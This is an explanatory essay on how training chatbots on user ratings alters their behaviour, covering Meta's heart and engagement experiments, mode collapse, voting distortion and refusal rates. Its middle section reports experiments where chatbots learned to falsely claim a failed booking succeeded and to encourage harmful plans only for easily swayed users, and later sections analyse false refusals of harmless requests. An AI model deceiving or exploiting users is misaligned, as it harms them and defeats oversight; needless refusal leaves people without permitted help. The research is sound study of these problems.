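The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. Such scores have no natural zero, so the size of the percentage changes means little. However, helpfulness fell further when hearts had more weight.

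The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions also tended to close the conversation, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users often give a heart when saying goodbye, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. A heart-trained version once answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

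The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate at which users gave hearts. It also correctly predicted that the two new versions would receive more hearts, but by the annotators' standards their answers had become less helpful. This failure therefore differs from the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the proxy stops matching the raters' preferences.

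Meta had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. New users who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. This may be only because enthusiastic people both give hearts and stay. The A/B test counted hearts, so it could not show whether a chatbot that gets more of them keeps more users.

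### Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

The heart experiment was a single round of training, but Meta went through 15 versions of its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and April 2025, the first seven before the public launch. Meta's goal was engagement rather than usefulness. Nie and colleagues divide engagement into breadth, which is roughly how regularly people used the chatbots, and depth, which is how much they used them when they did.

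The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. Meta also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written comments. Only continuation and thumbs-up proved reliable enough to use. Nie and colleagues give four reasons for concluding that even these were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

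Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the final answer instead. A reward model trained on these ratings scores long answers above short clarifying questions, even when the user's request is still unclear. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, during the thank-yous and good nights, so the reward model gives high scores to pleasantries and flattery, much as it did in the heart experiment.

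The other two problems concern the context of an answer. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied greatly between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. If 90% of ratings were positive in one activity and 50% in another, a model could predict ratings fairly well by recognising the activity and ignoring the answer. The models also relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. A user who is already delighted may give almost any answer a thumbs-up. The activity and the earlier mood are the same for any two answers to the same message, so they don't help a model decide which is better.

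Meta therefore gave user signals a smaller role. For each message, it had models write several candidate answers, ranked them mainly by the annotator-based score and partly by user signals, and used the best one as a training example. This limits how far the signals can change a chatbot's behavior, because they can only affect which of the existing answers is chosen.

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. The exception, version 12, left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%.

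Before each release, Meta had calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old one's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. On prompts from user traffic, version 12's win rate was 70.7%, which looked like the largest improvement yet. On prompts from internal testing it was only 43.7%, so the old version's answer usually scored higher. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led version 12 to give answers that its reward model could not score reliably, which is the failure Gao and colleagues had described.

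Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or an unusually high one, as a warning. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. Versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, and engagement rose again. The exact limit rests on little evidence, since only one released version had gone far beyond it. More generally, though, a very large improvement in the reward model's scores is a reason to doubt those scores.

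Emoji use also rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. Nie and colleagues link the excess to version 12's poor result, but version 11 was one of their best, so emoji alone are unlikely to explain the result. Meta then reduced emoji use by changing its annotation guidelines and training data, but it was still more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1. The reward was not the only cause, because the chatbot also copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. In one experiment, the researchers removed every emoji from answers before the reward model scored them, and the average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

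Where Meta did increase engagement, the increase does not show that people were better off. The training also somewhat weakened other abilities. Version 7, the last before the launch, solved 50.5% of the problems on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. Live user signals cannot have caused that drop, since the public was not yet using the chatbots, but it shows that a good character chatbot can be far from a good assistant.

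### Fewer refusals, not more

Meta's character chatbots refused less as the company learned from more users, the opposite of what we would expect if user feedback made chatbots over-cautious. On prompts from user traffic, false refusals fell from over 20% of answers in the early versions to under 5% in version 15. The share of answers with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%.

The false refusal rate on internal test prompts peaked at more than 30% in versions 5 and 6, before the public launch. Nie and colleagues attribute such peaks to over-cautious safety tuning, which later versions corrected. The internal rate was still about 20% by version 15, but these prompts may have been harder because they included deliberately awkward ones.

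User signals cannot be credited with all of the improvement, because Meta also regularly asked its annotators whether an answer was a false refusal and used their judgments in training. Those judgments could have reduced false refusals even without user signals.

The heart experiment gives more direct evidence of the effect of users' own reactions. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, because users seldom react warmly to being turned down. Removing such cases from the training data helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect. Without that reward, training on hearts would probably have made the assistant too willing to comply.

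Both studies therefore suggest that user feedback makes chatbots less likely to refuse, whether or not a refusal is justified. Character chatbots differ somewhat from other chatbots because people use them for entertainment, which a refusal spoils. Someone asking about drug interactions may appreciate a warning and rate it highly. But neither study gives any sign that users' ratings made a chatbot more cautious.

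### Users who are easily swayed

The figures from Meta and OpenAI are averages over very large numbers of people, so a chatbot could treat a few of them badly without changing the average much. Testing this on real people would be unethical. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users instead. One language model played the user and rated another's answers. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and repeatedly trained it on its highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

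In one scenario, users asked a chatbot to book travel, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the error and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement to use drugs, steal or commit violence, and the chatbot learned to give it. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

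The researchers then made most of the users in the second scenario sensible, leaving a minority who would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot received a short description of each user, which portrayed this minority as gullible or dependent on it. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions did not say these users were gullible. An A/B test of such a chatbot would probably show a slight improvement, because 2% of users would be more satisfied and the rest would notice no difference.

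Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were easily swayed, the scores did not differ. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario it led the chatbot to stop lying about the booking and instead try to talk users out of their trips, which was harder to detect.

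These experiments show that training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it would do so in a real product. The simulated users rewarded harmful advice because the researchers told them to. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would need to behave this way for the problem to arise, which seems reasonable. Their training method may also have made the problem more likely. Each round selected the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, so a single unusual and harmful answer could strongly influence the training.

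Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three scenarios adapted from the earlier work, with half of the users easily swayed. Their training method compares several answers to the same message, so a model is unlikely to learn a behaviour that it almost never produces. When the chatbot played a therapist and received descriptions of vulnerable users, larger models exploited those users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). When it was a general assistant and had to infer from a user's writing that they wanted approval, larger models exploited users more (+0.81), as they did in a scenario about political opinions (+0.72).

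Further tests suggested that larger models responded better to explicit signs of vulnerability but were also better at detecting and using a user's wish for approval. Safety training also mattered. In the therapist scenario, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitative behaviour. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would go wrong, nor did the models' answers before training. All the models were small by current standards, so it is unclear how the largest commercial ones would behave.

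As in Meta's heart experiment, refusals and expressions of caution lowered the reward. But in both advice scenarios, the simulated users gave higher ratings to answers that asked them a question, whereas training on hearts from Meta's real users halved the number of follow-up questions. Simulated users rate every answer immediately, while real people often wait until they are about to leave, so an experiment with simulated users can miss biases that come from when people choose to press the button.

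## Why can training on preferences make answers blander and more alike?

In a 2023 experiment, ChatGPT produced 1,008 jokes, and more than 90% of them were the same 25. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that a model gives a few of its possible answers nearly all the time. Any of the 25 jokes might amuse someone who hears it once. The repetition is obvious only to someone who reads hundreds of answers, but a user usually gets one and a rater compares two.

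The reward model in RLHF scores one answer at a time, so its score cannot depend on how often the chatbot has already told the same joke. Training can therefore turn a slight preference into a near-certain choice. If training fully maximises the standard RLHF objective, the chatbot's answers follow this formula, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting model tells two jokes equally often, and raters prefer the first 55% of the time. The first joke then scores 0.2 higher on the Bradley–Terry scale. Dividing that difference by a β of 0.1 gives 2, so the trained model tells the first joke exp(2), or about 7.4, times as often as the second. That is 88% of the time.

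This makes answers more alike, but they become blander only if raters' slight preferences tend towards familiar or cautious answers.

### A preference for familiar wording

People find familiar text easier to read, and psychologists have found that they tend to take this ease as a sign of truth and quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore prefer typical text even when it is no better, which is known as typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model gives it, since a base model has learned what text usually looks like. The reward then has two parts:

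r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

Two equally good answers keep their original proportions if α is zero, but if α is positive, the exponent is above 1 and the more typical answer becomes more common. For example, if the base model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, with α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Training raises the ratio between the answers from 1.5 to 1.5 to the power 6.7, which is about 15, so the split becomes about 94% to 6%.

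The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42–47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

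However, the example overstates the effect that this measurement implies. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per word fragment, but the exponent in the formula applies to the probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of n fragments is only 1 + α/(βn). The 60–40 split then becomes about 65–35 for answers of ten fragments and 61–39 for answers of a hundred.

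The bias could still have a large effect, because most pairs of answers differ far more in typicality than these two do. An answer one standard deviation more typical than another gains about 0.35 in reward. With β at 0.1, full training would multiply the odds of the model giving that answer rather than the other by about 33.

It is also unclear how much of α is what the researchers call typicality bias and how much is good judgment. The paired answers were equally correct, but the more typical one may have been clearer or better organised, and therefore more useful.

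Replacing human raters with an AI judge would probably not remove this bias. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that, across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. In the dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, the rates were 57% to 61%. This second test did not control for quality. More data would not help either, because a reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly will also reproduce their bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

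### Votes that ignore strength of preference

Suppose many people ask a chatbot whether to repair an old car or sell it. One answer tells them to sell, and another lists reasons for each choice. The table shows how much two groups of users would value each answer, on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

| Users | Direct answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 4 |
| 60% | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 6.4 | 4.6 |

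If everyone votes for the answer they value more, the hedged answer wins 60% of the votes, even though the direct answer is worth much more on average. The majority only slightly prefers the hedged answer, but each of their votes counts as much as a vote from someone who badly wanted a direct one. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, full training on these votes makes the chatbot hedge 98% of the time.

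Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace the problem to hidden context, which is anything that influences people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. In the car example, it is the user's group. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, a standard reward model ranks answers by their average share of votes against the alternatives, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value to users, as it does in the car example.

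One paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

Knowing more about the user would help more than counting votes differently. In the car example, a chatbot that gave each group the answer that group prefers would average a value of 7.0, compared with 6.4 if it gave everyone the direct answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose the more modest step of having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can find out where users disagree.

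In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's preferences really differed in this way, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. They collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example.

The result in the car example depends on people voting without error. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead assume that each person votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so people with only a slight preference often vote against it. If each point of value in the table counts as one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, the larger group votes for the hedged answer only 73% of the time, while the smaller group almost always votes for the direct one, so the direct answer wins with 56% of the votes. The hedged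 answer wins only if the larger group votes for it more than about 83% of the time.

Random voting therefore gives developers some information about how strong preferences are, but not enough to prevent all mistakes. Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average value any permitted model could achieve to the average value the method achieves. In the error-free car example, the ratio is 6.4/4.6, or about 1.4, when the chatbot always hedges.

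Their bounds depend on k, which measures how sharply votes respond to a difference in value when values run from 0 to 1. For large k, RLHF's distortion is at least about k, even if training can change the model without limit. If the model must stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. It keeps distortion to about k/2, and no method can guarantee less if each person compares only one pair of answers. It still would not have chosen the direct answer in the error-free example, because most people voted against it.

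Votes don't always favour caution. If the larger group had slightly preferred blunt or funny answers, the same arithmetic would have produced a chatbot that gave them. Arena's voters, for instance, liked very positive answers better than neutral ones. But a general answer has an advantage when people want different specific things. If three equal groups each want a different car recommendation, but prefer general advice to the other groups' choices, the general advice beats each recommendation by two votes to one.

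### Counting distinct answers

The simplest way to look for formulaic writing is to count stock phrases, as Meta did with emoji and goodbyes. Such counts are easy to make and interpret, but a model can vary its words while repeating its ideas. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories by a base model and a fully trained version of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counted only repeated phrases would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

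*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct answers instead. The researchers collected ten answers from each of 20 models to each of 1,100 requests that allow many good answers. Of these requests, 1,000 came from real ChatGPT users. Two answers count as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For example, changing the character names in a story but keeping the plot does not make it a different answer. The researchers trained a classifier to make this judgment, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of a small test set.

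They also calculated a combined score for variety and quality, with a maximum of 10. Repeated answers earn nothing, and later answers count for less because users may stop asking. The table lists six of the models with their average number of distinct answers out of ten.

| Model | Distinct answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
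| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest models gave the largest number of distinct answers, but variety alone is of little use. The small Llama model gave more than twice as many distinct answers as the large one, but its combined score for variety and quality was lower because many of its answers were poor. That score may be biased, since the researchers measured quality with a reward model, which could rate typical text too highly.

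Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the requests themselves. They all worked or studied at the same institution, so they probably varied less than the general public. Even so, their answers were more diverse than those of most models. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. In five attempts, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist three times, with slight changes in spelling, and Luna Cascade and Luna Mist once each.

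The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The test measures how narrow a model's range is, but not whether its answers are cautious or dull. For example, "Silver Mist" is a rather fanciful name for a horse, and it becomes tiresome only through repetition.

### How alike are different chatbots?

Users who switch to another company's chatbot may get much the same answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that different models often gave very similar responses. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

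The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two answers score close to 1 if their embeddings point in almost the same direction, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

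In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison is weak, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. Using the earlier study's data, they looked at pairs of answers that addressed the same request but expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real but much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

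Schaeffer and colleagues also asked a language model to identify what each metaphor compared time to. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. This disproves the claim about two clusters, but it makes the answers look more uniform, with one dominant idea and a few others. However, time was an unusually favourable example for showing uniformity, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

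Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. NoveltyBench did compare models directly with people, though only with eight researchers, and found that most models gave less varied answers than the people did.

### Asking for something different

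Users can still get much of the missing variety by asking for it. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a technique in which the user asks the model for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. The researchers expect a request for one joke to produce the most typical joke, and a request for several with probabilities to produce something closer to the range the base model learned. They tested this on poems, stories and jokes, scoring diversity from 0 to 100 by how much the answers differed in meaning.

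| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list, which alone accounted for nearly 90% of the gain for jokes and about 60% for stories. When 30 people rated the diversity of pairs of answers from 1 to 4, the list alone raised the score for jokes from 1.83 to 2.93, and adding probabilities raised it only to 3.01. For stories, the list barely changed the score (2.74 to 2.76), and adding probabilities raised it to 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for probabilities did worse on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o generated up to 100 answers to each question, it covered 93% of the answers if simply asked for all of them, and 87% if also asked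 for probabilities.

In NoveltyBench, telling a model in its system prompt to give each user a novel answer barely helped. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one worked much better, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro then matched the variety of the human answers. A model that is only told to be original may still give every user the same answer, because it has no record of the earlier answers it should avoid repeating.

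Rewording the request has less effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could have been chance, and the share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled.

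These results weaken Jiang and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the failure of a single sampling method, that only new training methods can restore variety. A company could also ask its model for several answers and show the user only one. This takes more computing time, though, and *Verbalized Sampling* reports that quality falls if the model produces too many answers at once. Until companies do something like this, people who ask once and accept the reply will keep getting the standard answer.

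### When people want the standard answer

For many requests, such as a question about the dose printed on a medicine packet, every user should get the same answer. This can be true even when the model is uncertain. If it estimates that a claim is 80% likely to be true, it should say "probably" every time rather than "yes" to four users and "no" to the fifth.

Some of the variety that training removes is mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained after they excluded wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among acceptable answers.

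Stories show the trade-off most clearly. The base model's 16 attempts at a story were equivalent to about 6.9 different stories, while the trained models' attempts were equivalent to about 2.6. But an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. A parent who wants one bedtime story is better off with the trained model, and may never find out that other parents got nearly the same story.

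Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not show how much variety users want. GPT-4o recommended a Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers about the best car to buy in 2023, while the eight researchers named eight different cars. Recommending the same car every time is reasonable if that car suits most people, but it may not suit someone with five children or a very small garage.

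In other cases, sameness makes each answer less useful. The nurse applying to work on a children's ward might rate a polished standard letter highly. But if 40 other applicants have sent the hospital almost the same letter, hers won't help her stand out. Raters who see only two letters cannot take this into account, and the nurse may never learn why she did not get an interview.

### How much of this comes from feedback?

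In a famous early case of collapse, users noticed in 2022 that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when they asked for a random number up to 100. Many blamed RLHF, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers. Ratings had still influenced the model, since they determined which answers it learned from. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF but did not settle on 97 in response to the same request. Some users still found the successor's poems more uniform, so one random-number test is weak evidence of a model's general range.

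Supervised fine-tuning can narrow or widen the range of a model's answers, depending on the model and the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models start out more varied than the data they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can correct the range in either direction.

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on which stage of training matters. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions from every stage, and collected 16 answers to each request across 15 tasks. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both are trained first with supervised fine-tuning, then on preference data without a separate reward model, and finally with reinforcement learning using automatically checked answers. A third group goes straight from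 the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning in the answers, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference training accounts for about a third of the Instruct models' total loss of variety, but only about 6% of the Think models', which had little variety left by that stage. The Think models' supervised examples came from just two other models, which probably explains much of their early loss. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety when they trained on examples from more sources. Because the stages affect one another, these percentages would change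 if the stages came in a different order.

Feedback may also have contributed indirectly, because some of the Instruct examples came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human preferences. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the website Gwern.net, argues that collapse spreads in this way from ChatGPT to models that have never gone through RLHF. It also suggests that developers tolerate collapse because the default answers improve immediately, while the loss of variety is apparent only across many answers.

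Preference training therefore does narrow a model's answers, but in the Olmo models it directly caused less than half of the loss of variety. There is even less evidence that ratings from a chatbot's own users have this effect. The Olmo preference data did not come from people using a commercial chatbot, and the HelpSteer ratings used to estimate α came from people hired to judge answers. Live users may also prefer familiar text, but when Meta trained its assistant on users' heart reactions, the answers became more cheerful and formulaic rather than more cautious.

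## If users dislike refusals, why do chatbots refuse harmless requests?

Like the hearts in Meta's experiment, votes on Arena don't support caution. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) examined 49,938 comparisons in which the user sent a single message and could declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier labelled 88% of a held-out test set correctly.

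The classifier separates ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical refusals, in which the model lacks the data or ability to answer. In an ethical disclaimer, the model raises a concern but still attempts the task.

| Answer | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
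| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Technical refusals won twice as often as ethical ones, though both leave the user without help. After adjusting for the models involved, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the request, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. This may be because people see "I don't have access to live prices" as a limit of the tool, but take "that would be inappropriate" as a judgement on themselves.

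Users were somewhat more accepting of refusals when the request was plainly improper. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech and illegal activity. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on flagged requests and 7% on the others. They did best on requests flagged for hate (17%, though there were only 41 of these) and illicit activity (15%). Longer ethical refusals also won more often, by about 9 percentage points for those one standard deviation above average length, perhaps because they tend to give reasons or suggest alternatives.

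The moderation tool flagged 30% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. The other 70% included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful requests, so not all of the unflagged cases were false refusals, but many probably were.

Companies can also lose users when their chatbots refuse requests. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to model which requests people make and which model they prefer. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky requests. If every company had to follow the same moderation rules, the proprietary models could gain market share. Market share here means the share of votes on a free website, where some people deliberately test the limits, so refusals may drive away a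 smaller share of paying customers.

A chatbot trained only to win votes would therefore refuse very little, much as Meta's character chatbots made fewer false refusals over successive versions. Many chatbots still refuse harmless requests because companies also have other training goals and concerns.

### When one mistake costs more than another

Suppose a company cannot tell whether a particular user means harm, but estimates the probability at p. If it answers a harmful request, it bears a cost H. If it refuses a harmless one, it bears a smaller cost c. The expected cost of answering is p·H and the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p)·c, so refusing is cheaper when:

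p > c / (c + H)

If a harmful answer costs a company 100 times as much as a false refusal, the threshold for refusing is a 1/101, or about 1%, chance of harm. Suppose a false refusal costs $1, and 100 requests each have a 2% chance of being harmful. Answering them all costs $200 on average, because about two are harmful and each costs $100. Refusing them all costs $98 on average. The company saves money by refusing, although it turns away about 98 harmless requests for every 2 harmful ones.

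| Cost of a harmful answer, in false refusals | Refuse when the chance of harm exceeds | Harmless requests refused per harmful one at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The company in this example has estimated the risk correctly, so understanding these requests better as a group would not change its decision. To decide differently, it would need a way to tell the 2 harmful requests from the other 98.

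These ratios are invented, and a sensible company would use different ones for different subjects. It can justify refusing some harmless questions about viruses because help with a biological weapon could kill many people. It has little reason to refuse a joke about lawyers, since a tasteless one might embarrass the company briefly.

The harm to the company may also differ from the harm to everyone else. Someone who receives a false refusal often closes the window without complaining, while a harmful answer can lead to a news story or a lawsuit. If the company notices only a fifth of the harm that false refusals do to its users, its threshold in the main example falls from 1% to 0.2%. But people may fail to trace some harm back to the chatbot, which would make the company too willing to answer. The calculation shows how a company can deliberately refuse many harmless requests, but not whether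 companies in general refuse too many.

Some evidence suggests that companies are more careful where they are more exposed to the public. *Dual Standards* compared how Gemini and ChatGPT respond to sensitive statements on their public websites and through the interfaces that software developers use to build on the same companies' models. GPT-4o classified 18% of answers on each website as moderated, compared with 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT through the developer interfaces.

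Most user signals come from the public products. If those signals determined how cautious a chatbot is, the websites should have been less cautious than the versions offered to outside developers. The pattern makes more sense if companies worry about what the general public, including children, might see under their brand. But the comparison does not establish this, because companies may also expect outside developers to add their own filters, or may give them a different version of the model.

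### How AI judges rate refusals

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of people to produce preference data and to compare candidate models. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same Arena comparisons to two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged, 27% when Llama judged, and 8% when users judged.

Part of this gap exists because AI judges rarely declare ties, which raises the win rates they give to every kind of answer. Excluding ties makes the comparison fairer.

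| Wins as a share of decided comparisons | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges' verdicts were close to users' on normal answers and fairly close on technical refusals, but much more favorable to ethical refusals. Pasch also adjusted for length, similarity to the request and whether the other model had refused. With these adjustments, an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal reduced it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

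Even with AI judges, refusals lost more often than they won, so a model trained only on GPT-4o's judgments would still learn to answer most requests. But developers usually combine several rewards, and a smaller penalty for refusing is easier for another reward to outweigh. On the Bradley–Terry scale, ethical refusals scored about 1.9 points below the answers they faced in users' decided votes, but only about 0.5 points below in GPT-4o's. Suppose a separate safety reward adds one point for refusing any request that looks risky. The refusal would still be 0.9 points behind with users' votes, so training would discourage it, but 0.5 points ahead with GPT-4o's, so training would encourage it.

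Pasch warns of a feedback loop in which models that have learned to favour refusals reward them in the next generation. The results are consistent with this, but they do not show why the judges favour refusals. An AI judge has usually had safety training, so it may treat a refusal as the approved response. It is also unaffected when a model refuses, whereas the user on Arena wanted an answer and did not get one. People who had not asked the question might be just as lenient, but the study did not include any. Some of the refusals were also correct, so an evaluator that always agreed with the users would sometimes be wrong.

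### Learning from alarming words

In safety training, developers show a model many harmful requests paired with refusals. They want it to learn which requests are dangerous, but it can learn to refuse based on any feature these requests share, such as a word that often appears in them.

Suppose that 100 requests in a chatbot's safety training data mention morphine, and 90 of them come from people who want to misuse it. Among the chatbot's real users, perhaps one such request in 100 is improper, and the rest come from patients, students, novelists and nurses, such as the one whose cover letter mentions giving patients morphine. A model that had perfectly learned the association between morphine and misuse from its training data would greatly overestimate the chance that these users meant harm. A reward model trained on similar examples would make the same mistake when it scored the chatbot's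 answers.

Here the model overestimates the chance of harm, whereas in the cost calculation the company estimated it correctly and refused anyway. The developer could correct the model's overestimate by adding harmless requests that mention morphine, with good answers to them, to the training data.

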